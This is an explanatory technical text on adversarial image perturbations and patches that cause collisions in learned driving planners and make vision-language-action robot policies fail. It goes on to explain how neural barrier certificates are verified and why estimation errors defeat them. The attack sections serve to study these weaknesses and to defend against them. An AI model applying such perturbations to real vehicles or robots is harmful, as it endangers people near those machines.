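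*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) tested four such planners. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and refines them before scoring. GTRS-DP chooses from 4,096 paths, GTRS-Aug from 8,192 and GTRS-Dense from 16,384. The attacker knew each planner's parameters and changed only the front camera's image, by at most 8 grey levels per pixel.

The attack pushed the planned path towards fast driving straight ahead, large sideways movements and abrupt braking. In the patch version, Bouzidi and colleagues digitally pasted a patch over half the width and half the height of the nearest suitable vehicle in the image. They used the same patch for all scenes in a recorded drive, whereas the per-pixel attack computed a new perturbation for each scene. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

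| Planner | No attack | Per-pixel attack | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The two columns without an attack differ, probably because the patch tests used only scenes with a suitable vehicle nearby. The per-pixel attack also sent many cars off the road. For GTRS-DP, this happened in 60.4 percent of scenes, up from 3.5 percent without the attack. The paper's conclusion gives 60.4 percent as the highest collision rate, but its results table lists that figure under off-road driving.

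Patches did much less damage than per-pixel changes, which is unsurprising because a patch has to work in many scenes. They raised GTRS-DP's collision rate by only 1.3 percentage points. But GTRS-DP had the highest collision rate of the four under the per-pixel attack, so it probably isn't robust in general. More likely, the search failed to find an effective patch for it. On one recorded drive, a patch did raise its collision rate from 8.3 to 25 percent, but those percentages are consistent with just one collision in 12 scenes before the patch and three after.

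Bouzidi and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of scenes in which the planner's overall score falls at all. Against GTRS-DP, the adversarial patch succeeded in 61 percent of scenes and a random patch in 55 percent, although the random patch caused no additional collisions. The success rate is therefore nearly useless for judging safety, and the collision rates are much more informative.

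The attack's objective also mattered here. Another attack with the same pixel bound was designed to change the image features as much as possible, regardless of the resulting path. It left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0 percent and reduced GTRS-Dense's from 7.9 to 5.7 percent. A planner's internal features can change greatly while the same path, or another safe one, still scores highest.

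Very small perturbations can cause collisions if the attacker aims for a dangerous path. In a separate test on GTRS-Aug, perturbations of at most 2 grey levels raised the collision rate from 11 to 30 percent. The rate reached 51 percent with a bound of 8 grey levels, and raising the bound to 32 added only 4 more percentage points.

None of these attacks ran in a full closed loop. The benchmark, NAVSIM, uses recorded scenes. The planner chooses a path from one set of images, and a simulated car follows it for a few seconds while other traffic moves as it did in the recording. A real car would take new images along the way and might correct the mistake, but an attacker could alter those images too. The collision rates could therefore be higher or lower than they would be on a road.

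### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action policy is a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and computes a robot arm's next movement. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a single patch that works on policies whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. They optimised it on one policy, OpenVLA, and then tested it on others.

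The patch covered about 5 percent of the image. Lu and colleagues made one version from simulated scenes and the other, which they label "physical", from recordings of real robots. They tested both in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of household tasks, using 100 runs per group. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot failed its task.

| Policy | No patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from real recordings |
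|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, known to the attacker | 23.5 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 1.8 | 94.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenVLA-oft | 3.0 | 56.5 | 38.5 |
| π0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 16.5 |

The failure rate without a patch matters most for OpenVLA, which failed nearly a quarter of its tasks under that condition. A patch of random noise raised the rate only to 28.3 percent, so covering part of the image explains little of the attack's effect.

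OpenVLA-oft and OpenVLA-oft-w are versions of OpenVLA with further training. OpenVLA-oft has four policies, one for each group of tasks, while OpenVLA-oft-w uses one policy for all four groups. They probably still process images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65 percent of the variation in a target policy's image features from those of the policy they had access to. They designed the patch to change these shared features. When they removed that part of the objective, OpenVLA-oft's failure rate under the patch from real recordings dropped from 38.5 to about 14 percent.

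π0 has a different architecture and different training data, and the patches raised its failure rate by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points. Older patches did even worse. One made OpenVLA fail every task but increased π0's failure rate by just half a percentage point. Transfer between related policies is therefore a serious problem, while the evidence for a patch that works on any robot policy is weak.

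Patch size also has a large effect. With the patch from real recordings, OpenVLA-oft failed about 20 percent of its runs when the patch covered 3 percent of the image and about 79 percent when it covered 10 percent. Lu and colleagues placed the patches where they did not hide objects in the scene, so the network's reaction to the pattern probably caused these failures rather than a blocked view.

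They also tested the patch on a physical robot, with three tasks and three repetitions. The robot failed every attempt, wherever they put the patch. If that means nine runs, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 72 percent. They present these trials as a qualitative demonstration and report no failure rate for the same robot without the patch.

All of these numbers measure task failure. A robot arm that stops halfway, misses the bowl or picks up the wrong object has failed, but it may not have hit anything or left its permitted workspace. Many of these failures could therefore be safe by the strict definition. An arm could also complete its task but hit something on the way.

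In the attack model, the patch appears in every image, so the failure rates don't show whether a robot would recover if someone removed the patch halfway through. Recovery would depend partly on the physical state by then, because a policy may compute normal movements as soon as the image is clean and still fail the task if the arm has already dropped a glass.

### Safeguards in the tested systems

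Sato and colleagues attacked a real car with automatic emergency braking switched on, and the car hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials. They injected a trace of the attack into the car instead of laying a patch on the road, so the trials show what happens after lane centering has gone wrong but not whether a printed patch would fool the camera. Emergency braking is also a limited safeguard because it reacts to obstacles and doesn't keep a car in its lane.

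Nguyen and colleagues' small vehicles had built-in limits on steering commands. When the attacker replaced the network's output with a very different command, these limits made the vehicle fall back to more cautious control in only 1.8 percent of trials. Such limits can catch an extreme command but not a moderate turn at the wrong moment, because they don't account for where the road is.

Two of the generative planners, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, predict whether each candidate path will cause a collision or leave the road, and use these predictions when scoring the path. Their collision rates still rose to 45.0 and 25.8 percent under the per-pixel attack. The predictions come from the same camera features as the rest of the score, so a change to the image can corrupt both. GTRS-Dense had the lowest collision rate of the four planners, but it also chooses from the most paths, so its safety predictions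 may not be the reason.

None of the four planners had a separate safety filter between the chosen path and the car, and the robot policies likewise turned images directly into movements. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a filter that isn't a learned network and checks the geometry of each path before the car follows it. Such a filter would need reliable positions for the road edge and the surrounding traffic. If it got them from the attacked camera, it could approve a path that leads into another car.

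## What a neural barrier certificate proves and how it is checked

A barrier function gives a safety filter a rule for separating safe actions from unsafe ones. A verification tool can prove that a machine following this rule stays in its safe set, provided that the filter has the machine's true state.

### Three conditions for a fixed controller

Suppose an engineer has already chosen the controller k. The closed loop is then ẋ = f(x, k(x)), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, want to prove that no trajectory from a set of initial states reaches a set of unsafe states. Their barrier certificate has the opposite sign to h. In terms of h, it has to satisfy three conditions:

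1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. ḣ(x) > 0 at every state where h(x) = 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. By the chain rule,

ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x, k(x)),

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how steeply h rises with each state variable. This formula needs only the current state, so nobody has to solve the equations of motion to check the third condition.

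To see why the conditions are sufficient, suppose a trajectory starts with h ≥ 0 and later has h < 0. Since h changes continuously, there is a last moment before it becomes negative at which h = 0. Because h is negative right after that moment, it cannot be rising at that moment. But the third condition requires h to rise whenever it equals zero, so no such trajectory exists. The set h(x) ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant, and it contains no unsafe state.

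The strict inequality matters because the weaker condition, ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary, does not by itself keep the state in the safe set. For example, if ẋ = −1 and h(x) = x³, then ḣ = −3x², which is zero at the boundary x = 0. The weaker condition holds there, but the state still passes through zero and h becomes negative. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lets the controller use the weaker inequality but requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary, which rules out x³.

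For a loop that runs in steps, such as the taxiing simulation, the third condition simplifies to requiring h(x_{t+1}) ≥ 0 whenever h(x_t) ≥ 0. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) cites a standard result that such a system is safe exactly when a barrier certificate exists. If the system is safe, setting h to 1 at every state it can reach and to −1 everywhere else gives a valid certificate, but a useless one, because writing it down requires already knowing the reachable set. The hard part is finding an h that is simple enough to compute and check.

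### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A control barrier function doesn't need a fixed controller. It applies to systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) now stands for the motion without any control and g(x) describes how the action u changes that motion. Dean and colleagues require that, at every state in the safe set, some action satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

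The symbols have the following meanings:

- L_f h(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x) is the rate at which h would change without control.
- L_g h(x) = ∇h(x) · g(x) is the effect of each unit of action on that rate.
- α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, which the designer chooses.

The left side is ḣ. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks near the boundary and reaches zero on it. If α(h) = h, the condition is ḣ ≥ −h, which implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t). A machine that starts with h above zero therefore keeps it above zero forever.

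Dean and colleagues allow u to take any value, but real machines have limits. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires that at least one action within those limits satisfy the condition. The lane-keeping function h(x) = L/2 − |d| fails the condition even without such limits. Steering changes the car's heading first and its offset only later, so L_g h(x) = 0 and the steering command does not appear in the inequality.

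Given a valid h, a filter can correct any other controller. Let k_d(x) be the action that this controller proposes, for example the output of a driving network. The filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k_d(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times per second. If the proposed action already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it picks the nearest action that does. With one inequality and no limits on u, the solution has a closed form:

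u = k_d + max(0, −α(h) − L_f h − L_g h k_d) · (L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖².

The maximum is the amount by which the proposed action violates the inequality, and the last factor gives the direction of the smallest change to the action that would satisfy it.

### A machine that approaches a wall

In a one-dimensional example of the filter, a machine moves in a straight line towards a wall. Its state x is its distance from the wall in metres, and the controller sets its velocity directly, so ẋ = u. The machine gets closer to the wall when u is negative. Let h(x) = x and α(h) = h.

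Here f(x) = 0, g(x) = 1 and ∇h(x) = 1, so the barrier condition is

u ≥ −x.

At a distance of x metres, the machine may approach at no more than x metres per second. The nominal command is −1 m/s, which by itself would drive the machine into the wall. The filter turns it into

u = max(−1, −x).

Suppose the machine starts 3 metres away. It drives at full speed for the first 2 seconds, since −1 satisfies the inequality as long as x is at least 1. It then slows down, and its distance from the wall shrinks as e^(−(t−2)), which never reaches zero. The machine is 37 centimetres from the wall after 3 seconds, 5 centimetres after 5 seconds, and 7 millimetres after 7 seconds.

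The function α determines how late the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 5h, the machine would keep its full speed until it was 20 centimetres away and then brake five times as sharply. Both versions are safe in theory, but a real machine might not be able to brake that hard.

The proof also assumes the controller updates its command continuously. If it instead holds each command for T seconds, the distance near the wall changes from x to (1 − T)x with each command. At ten commands per second, the distance shrinks by 10 percent each step, but with T = 1.5 the machine would hit the wall. The filter also uses the true distance, and an overestimate would let the machine approach too fast.

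### Training a neural barrier

In the wall example, a working h is easy to guess. For other systems, engineers have long used convex optimisation to search for polynomial barriers, but this method limits the dynamics it can handle as well as the form of h. Vertovec and colleagues mention a two-variable test system called Darboux, for which researchers reportedly found no polynomial barrier of degree below 6. A neural network can represent many more forms of h, and training it requires only sample states and the equations of motion.

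Zhao and colleagues train two networks together, one for the controller and one for the barrier. They sample states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the whole domain, then add up a penalty for each violated condition. In terms of h, the penalties are:

- max(0, m₁ − h(x)) at sampled initial states,
- max(0, m₂ + h(x)) at sampled unsafe states,
- max(0, m₃ − ḣ(x)) at samples where h(x) is close to zero.

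The margins m₁, m₂ and m₃ are small numbers that make the requirements slightly stricter than the conditions themselves. When the total is zero, the barrier satisfies all three conditions at every sample.

For a control barrier function, the third penalty has to reflect the best available action. Vertovec and colleagues take the maximum of L_g h(x) u over the permitted actions. This is easy to compute when each component of u has its own upper and lower limit, because the maximum lies at a combination of those limits. They train the network first to separate safe from unsafe states, and then to satisfy the condition on ḣ. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) solves a version of the filter's quadratic program at each sample that allows the inequality to be violated but penalises the violation. The training penalty is then based on the size of the violation in the solution.

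A loss of zero still proves nothing about the states between the samples. If the samples lie 1 centimetre apart, h can be positive on a strip of unsafe states half a centimetre wide without any penalty. Zhao and colleagues had this problem with a small example, a car with two state variables, a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier with 10. They first trained with all margins at zero, then raised them when verification failed. Verification succeeded once m₃ was 0.01. It took 8.27 seconds, while the initial training took about 26 seconds on average.

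A failed check can improve the next round of training. In SEEV, the verifier returns a counterexample, a state at which the barrier violates a condition. The training program adds this state to its samples and retrains, repeating the loop until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The loop isn't guaranteed to finish, because changing h to fix one violation can cause another elsewhere.

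A successful check applies only to the equations given to the verifier. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, point out that most neural certificates hold only for fixed, undisturbed dynamics. They train theirs to tolerate a bounded error in the next state, and report that the certified bound on this error is up to 4.6 times as large as for an ordinary certificate.

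### Logical solvers and exact enumeration

Verification tools usually prove a condition by searching for a counterexample. For the third condition, that is a state with h(x) = 0 and ḣ(x) ≤ 0. If the tool shows that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver does this for general formulas. It combines logical reasoning with arithmetic on real numbers, and it accepts formulas that contain sines, exponentials and neural networks. Zhao and colleagues used the solver iSAT3, and later papers mostly compare their methods with dReal and Z3. The approach is slow, and according to Zhang and colleagues, dReal can typically handle only systems with three state variables or small networks.

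Networks built from ReLU neurons allow a faster method. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains that fixing which neurons are on makes the network an affine function, a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The states that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides.

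The following function contains a single ReLU neuron:

F(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) − x + 1.

Suppose we want to prove that F(x) > 0 for all x from 0 to 2. The neuron is off for x below 0.5, where F(x) = 1 − x, and on for x above 0.5, where F(x) = x. Both pieces have their minimum at x = 0.5, where F is 0.5, so the claim is true.

In a ReLU barrier, the gradient of h is constant within each region. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this to turn the search for counterexamples in a region into an optimisation problem. This becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly, if the actions have no limits, their effect g doesn't depend on the state, and f is linear. The boundaries between regions need a separate check because h has no single gradient there.

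The number of regions makes the check difficult. Four layers of 8 neurons have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible on-off patterns. Most never occur, and only regions that cross the boundary h(x) = 0 matter for the third condition. SEEV finds one boundary region, switches one neuron at a time to find its neighbours, and keeps those that also cross the boundary. It then tries faster sufficient tests on each region and runs the full test only when these fail.

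Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of regions to check by adding a training penalty that encourages neighbouring states on the boundary to share an on-off pattern. In a problem where one spacecraft approaches another, with six state variables, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627 for a network with four layers of 8 neurons. The barrier still covered as much of the permitted region as before. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, verification ran out of time without the penalty.

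The table gives run times for some of their largest networks. The 2023 column refers to the earlier exact method.

| System | State variables | Layers × neurons | SEEV | 2023 method | dReal, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 3.3 s | 631 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 20.6 s | 207 s | over 3 h |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 60.1 s | 299 s | not usable |
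| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 22.4 s | over 3 h | over 3 h |

The solvers could not handle the spacecraft directly because they need an explicit formula for the controlled system, and the spacecraft's action comes from solving an optimisation problem. The eight-variable system took less time to check than the six-variable one, partly because it had fewer boundary regions, so the number of state variables alone is a poor guide to run time. The networks are very small by modern standards. Zhang and colleagues say that higher-dimensional systems remain challenging, and their method only works for ReLU networks.

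### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation avoids listing the regions by bounding each neuron's output with two straight lines, one from below and one from above, and combining the lines into bounds on the whole function. If the lower bound on F is positive over a set of states, F is positive there too.

In the example, z = 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 2. The neuron could therefore be on or off. For a neuron whose input ranges from l < 0 to r > 0, Vertovec and colleagues use the bounds

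0 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l).

With l = −1 and r = 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. It is exact at both ends of the range, but at z = 0 it gives 0.75 instead of 0. Since the neuron enters F with a plus sign, the lower bound on F uses the lower line:

F(x) ≥ 0 − x + 1 = 1 − x.

At x = 2 this bound is −1, although the true minimum of F is 0.5. The result is inconclusive because the bound does not rule out negative values of F.

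Branch and bound splits the range in half. For x from 1 to 2, z is always positive, so the neuron is on and F(x) = x ≥ 1. For x from 0 to 1, z can still have either sign, and the bound 1 − x falls to 0, which is too low for the proof. Splitting this half at 0.5 gives two pieces in which the neuron is either off or on throughout. F is at least 0.5 in both, which completes the proof with three pieces in total.

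A better lower line makes the splitting unnecessary. The line az lies on or below max(0, z) for any slope a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5,

F(x) ≥ 0.5(2x − 1) − x + 1 = 0.5

over the whole range. α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, searches for good slopes of this kind automatically. The α in its name has nothing to do with the function α in the barrier condition. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it for control problems. It treats the network, the controller and the dynamics as one long chain of simple operations, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces of the state space at once. Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of SMT solvers largely to their limited use of such parallel hardware.

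In discrete time, the verifier can bound h at the next state directly. In continuous time, it has to bound ḣ, which contains the gradient of the network multiplied by the dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues compute linear bounds on both factors and then need a bound on their product. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right side contains no product of two unknowns, so it is linear again. This step is called a McCormick relaxation. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. If the bounds on a piece prove neither that the condition holds nor that it is violated, they split that piece along its longest edge. Most of the splitting happens where h or the barrier condition is close to zero.

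For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.66 seconds on one benchmark and 5.83 seconds on another, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The slowest of the six benchmarks had only two layers of 64 neurons but took 36 minutes and about 3 million pieces, so the shape of the barrier and the dynamics can matter more than the number of neurons.

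These times do not show whether bound propagation is faster than SEEV, because the two studies used different activation functions and mostly different systems. Vertovec and colleagues use tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, because it gave them the largest safe sets. SEEV cannot verify tanh networks.

### What samples can guarantee

Sampling is attractive because it works without the system's equations, as long as a simulator can compute the next state. But the guarantee depends on what else is known.

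Suppose a tester draws N states independently at random and none violates the barrier conditions. If a fraction p of all states violated them, the probability of drawing no violating state would be (1 − p)ᴺ. With 10,000 samples, this probability is below 1 percent for any p above about 0.046 percent. The tester can therefore state with 99 percent confidence that at most about 0.046 percent of states violate the conditions, regardless of the number of state variables.

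The percentage of sampled states that satisfy the barrier conditions is much weaker evidence of safety than a barrier certificate. The remaining violations may be concentrated on the boundary of the safe set, where a trajectory would leave it. The percentage also covers only states the tester drew at random, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker who steers the machine would reach a violation.

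Checking sampled states can give a full proof if the quantities being checked cannot change too quickly between samples. Suppose the quantity that must stay positive changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is called a Lipschitz constant). If the quantity is at least Lr at every sample, and every state is less than r from a sample, then it is positive everywhere. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of argument to bound the error of a learned model of the dynamics between grid points. But with 100 grid points per variable, two state variables require 10,000 samples and six require a trillion. Zhang and colleagues call such dense sampling computationally prohibitive.

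Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. In a traffic network, for example, having more cars on the roads now does not lead to fewer cars later. They also require every state larger than an unsafe state to be unsafe, which makes sense if unsafe means too congested. They then train a monotone barrier. If the condition holds at the largest corner of a box of states, it holds everywhere in the box, so checking a few corners can replace checking a dense grid. They verified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659.

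Those are by far the largest systems mentioned here, but the method can't be applied directly to steering. In the taxiing loop, an aircraft further to the left turns further to the right, so a larger offset leads to a smaller heading at the next step. This violates monotonicity, as feedback that corrects a position error often does. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but a proof for the larger system may fail even if the original is safe.

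### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A valid barrier can still be more cautious than necessary. For the aircraft avoiding a tree, the safe sets that Zhang and colleagues verified without the extra penalty covered 84 to 92 percent of the safe region. A filter built on such a barrier may reject harmless actions. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest possible safe set.

Let ℓ(x) measure how far the state is inside the permitted region, such as the distance to the edge of the runway. The value function V(x) is the smallest value ℓ will ever take if the machine starts at x and always takes the best actions. Some sequence of actions keeps the machine in the permitted region exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. The largest safe set is therefore the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0, and every valid control barrier function describes a subset of it.

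Dynamic programming computes V by looking one short time step further ahead in each round. It starts with V₀(x) = ℓ(x) and repeats

V_{j+1}(x) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of V_j(x′) ),

where x′ is the state that action u leads to after one step. The minimum records the worst margin so far, and the maximum picks the best action. When the values stop changing, they are the answer, up to the error from using finite steps. In continuous time, the same idea leads to the differential equation that gives the method its name. To allow for disturbances, the computation also takes the minimum over all disturbances that could follow each action.

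If the machine in front of the wall has inertia, the controller sets its acceleration, up to 1 m/s² in either direction, rather than its velocity. At 2 m/s, the machine needs 2 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the wall, ℓ = 1.5 but V = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a collision is already unavoidable. The barrier h(x) = x would still classify this state as safe, whereas V excludes it without anyone calculating a braking distance by hand.

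The limitation is again the size of the grid. The taxiing aircraft has three state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points, which is easily manageable. Lin and colleagues used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability for their taxiing analysis. The spacecraft has six variables, so its grid would have a trillion points. Storing a four-byte number for each point would take 4 terabytes, and every round of the computation would have to update every number. A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but its errors may put unsafe states in the safe set, so it needs the same kind of verification as any other neural barrier.

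## Why the proof does not cover a perturbed image

A barrier proof assumes that the controller knows the true state. An attack on the camera makes that assumption false without changing the barrier function or the laws of motion, so the proof remains correct but no longer applies to the running machine.

### The step that fails

For a controller k that satisfies the barrier condition, the proof relies on the inequality

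L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) k(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The state x has two roles here. In h, L_f h and L_g h, it is where the machine physically is. In k(x), it is what the controller receives. Under attack the controller receives x̂ = q(y + Δ) instead, so the inequality that would keep the machine safe is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) k(x̂) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Nobody has proved this. Verification covers every state in the safe set, so if x̂ lies in that set, it does establish that

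L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) k(x̂) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

But this only means that k(x̂) would be a safe action for a machine at x̂. The real machine is at x, where the same action may reduce h too quickly.

A safety filter has the same problem if it uses the same estimate. It solves its quadratic program with x̂ in place of x and finds an action that satisfies the constraint at x̂, but not necessarily at x. The difference between x̂ and x is a perception error, which *ATOM-CBF* (2025) calls the central challenge for perception-based safe control.

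The proof still holds if the filter gets the true state from a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. It makes no assumption about the action the controller proposes, so such a filter would correct even a controller whose images the attacker had replaced entirely. The guarantee fails when the state the filter receives is wrong, and if the camera is the only sensor, the filter has to get the state from the same images that the attacker can perturb.

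### The wall example with a wrong distance

In the wall example, the filtered command was u = max(−1, −x), and the machine approached the wall without ever reaching it. Suppose an attacker now makes the estimator report half a metre too much, so that x̂ = x + 0.5. The filter then computes

u = max(−1, −(x + 0.5)).

This is zero only at x = −0.5, so the machine comes to rest half a metre past the wall. If it starts 3 metres away, it keeps its full speed for 2.5 seconds and reaches the wall after about 3.2 seconds, still moving at half a metre per second, with an estimated distance of 0.5 metres. It hits the wall even though h is a valid barrier, the filter calculates correctly, and every logged value of h(x̂) would be positive.

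Changing α doesn't move the resting point. With α(h) = 5h, the machine would hit the wall at its full speed of 1 m/s, because it would start to brake only when the estimated distance fell to 20 centimetres. A smaller α makes the impact gentler but doesn't prevent it. Even an overestimate of 1 millimetre would put the resting point 1 millimetre past the wall. An underestimate is harmless here because the machine stops short of the wall.

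To see where the inequality breaks in general, write a(x) = L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) and b(x) = L_g h(x). The filter checks that a(x̂) + b(x̂)u is at least zero, but safety depends on a(x) + b(x)u. The difference between the two is

[a(x) − a(x̂)] + [b(x) − b(x̂)]u.

The first bracket is the error in how much room the machine has and how it moves without control. In the wall example, this error is x − x̂ = −0.5 and accounts for the whole failure. The second bracket is the error in how an action changes h. Suppose a robot is to the right of an obstacle but the estimate places it to the left. To increase the distance, the filter sends the robot left, into the obstacle.

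*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) uses a similar split to design a more robust filter. It also reports a test of a standard filter on a four-legged robot that estimated its own position as it walked. The estimate drifted, and the robot collided with an obstacle.

Ordinary estimation errors can therefore take a system out of its safe set without any attacker. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance, with a safe set that limited its pitch angle and how fast that angle changed. Their estimator learned from 800 images from a virtual camera. With a standard filter, the Segway left the safe set, although the estimation error never exceeded 0.183 in the simulation's units. It also left the safe set when they subtracted a constant from the measured pitch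 angle, the same kind of error as in the wall example.

In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) simulated a robot in a corridor that extends 1 unit to either side of its centre. They deliberately shifted every estimated state variable towards zero, so that the robot appeared safer than it was. The standard filter failed when the error-scaling parameter was only 0.1, which corresponds to a position error of less than 0.08 units at the corridor's edge.

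Miao and colleagues collected 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which a learned perception system led to a safety violation. They selected only failures, so the number doesn't measure how often such failures occur. But the scenarios show that the problem isn't limited to one badly trained estimator or one unusual vehicle, since the weather, the road and the controller varied.

### How much error the proof tolerates

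A valid barrier may still tolerate a small error without any change to its design. To find out how much, Nanayakkara and colleagues treat the wrong action as an actuation error, as if the controller had computed k(x) correctly but the motor had carried out something slightly different. The rate of change of h under attack is then

ḣ = [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) k(x)] + L_g h(x) [k(x̂) − k(x)].

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the rate without an attack. Let σ be its smallest value on the boundary of the safe set, where h(x) = 0. This is the slack, the speed at which h rises there beyond what the proof needs. The attack can reduce ḣ by at most

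‖L_g h(x)‖ · ‖k(x̂) − k(x)‖.

If the controller has the Lipschitz constant L_k, the action changes by at most L_k‖x̂ − x‖. If the estimator has the constant L_q and makes no error on clean images, then ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ L_q ε. Putting these together, ḣ remains nonnegative on the boundary if

σ ≥ ‖L_g h‖ · L_k · L_q · ε.

The safe set then remains forward invariant under every perturbation within the pixel bound, if the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary. For an end-to-end controller, a single Lipschitz constant for the network π replaces the product L_k L_q.

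The wall machine can illustrate the size of this margin. Suppose its filter demands u ≥ −x̂ + 0.1, so that with a correct estimate it stops 10 centimetres before the wall. Then σ = 0.1 and ‖L_g h‖ = L_k = 1. Suppose also that L_q = 50, which means that changing every pixel by 1 percent of the brightness range can move the estimate by up to half a metre. The tolerated pixel bound is

ε = 0.1 / (1 · 1 · 50) = 0.002,

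or about half a grey level. In an ordinary 8-bit image, the smallest possible change to a pixel is one grey level, so this guarantee wouldn't cover any actual change to a stored image. The taxiing attack with ε = 0.021 would require more than ten times as much slack.

These values are illustrative, but L_q = 50 isn't especially pessimistic. For the earlier example estimator, which weights each of 128 pixels by 2 metres, L_q would be 256 and the tolerated change would be a tenth of a grey level.

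The estimator's error on unaltered images also reduces the slack. If this error can reach e₀, the condition becomes σ ≥ ‖L_g h‖ L_k (e₀ + L_q ε). An error of 10 centimetres would use up the wall machine's whole margin without any attack. Some of this error may be unavoidable, because a single photograph usually doesn't show how fast a car is moving. Such a photograph doesn't meet Dean and colleagues' assumption that each measurement determines the state uniquely.

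On the other hand, the formula can be far too cautious. It assumes that the estimator and the controller are most sensitive at the same point, and that the resulting error pushes the machine straight towards the boundary. A system that fails this test may still be safe, and a more precise analysis might prove it.

### Why a minimally invasive filter has no slack

The slack of 0.1 in this calculation came from an extra term in the filter's inequality, which the standard filter does not have. With a single constraint and no limits on u, whenever the standard filter has to correct an action, the corrected action satisfies the barrier condition with equality. On the boundary, where α(h) = 0, this means ḣ = 0.

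So σ = 0 wherever the filter has to intervene on the boundary, and the formula then gives a tolerated ε of zero. There may be plenty of slack at states where the controller already proposes an action that moves the machine inwards, but the guarantee has to hold on the whole boundary, and an attacker would look for places where the controller pushes outwards. Changing the controller's action as little as possible makes the filter attractive in normal operation, but it also removes the filter's tolerance to estimation errors.

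A barrier certificate for a fixed controller leaves slightly more room for perturbation, because it requires ḣ to be strictly positive on the boundary. If the boundary is closed and bounded, some positive σ must exist. A verifier that only checks ḣ > 0 doesn't report the size of σ, but it could instead check ḣ ≥ σ for a chosen value. With the other values above and σ = 0.01, the size of the training margin that Zhao and colleagues used, the tolerated change would be about a twentieth of a grey level.

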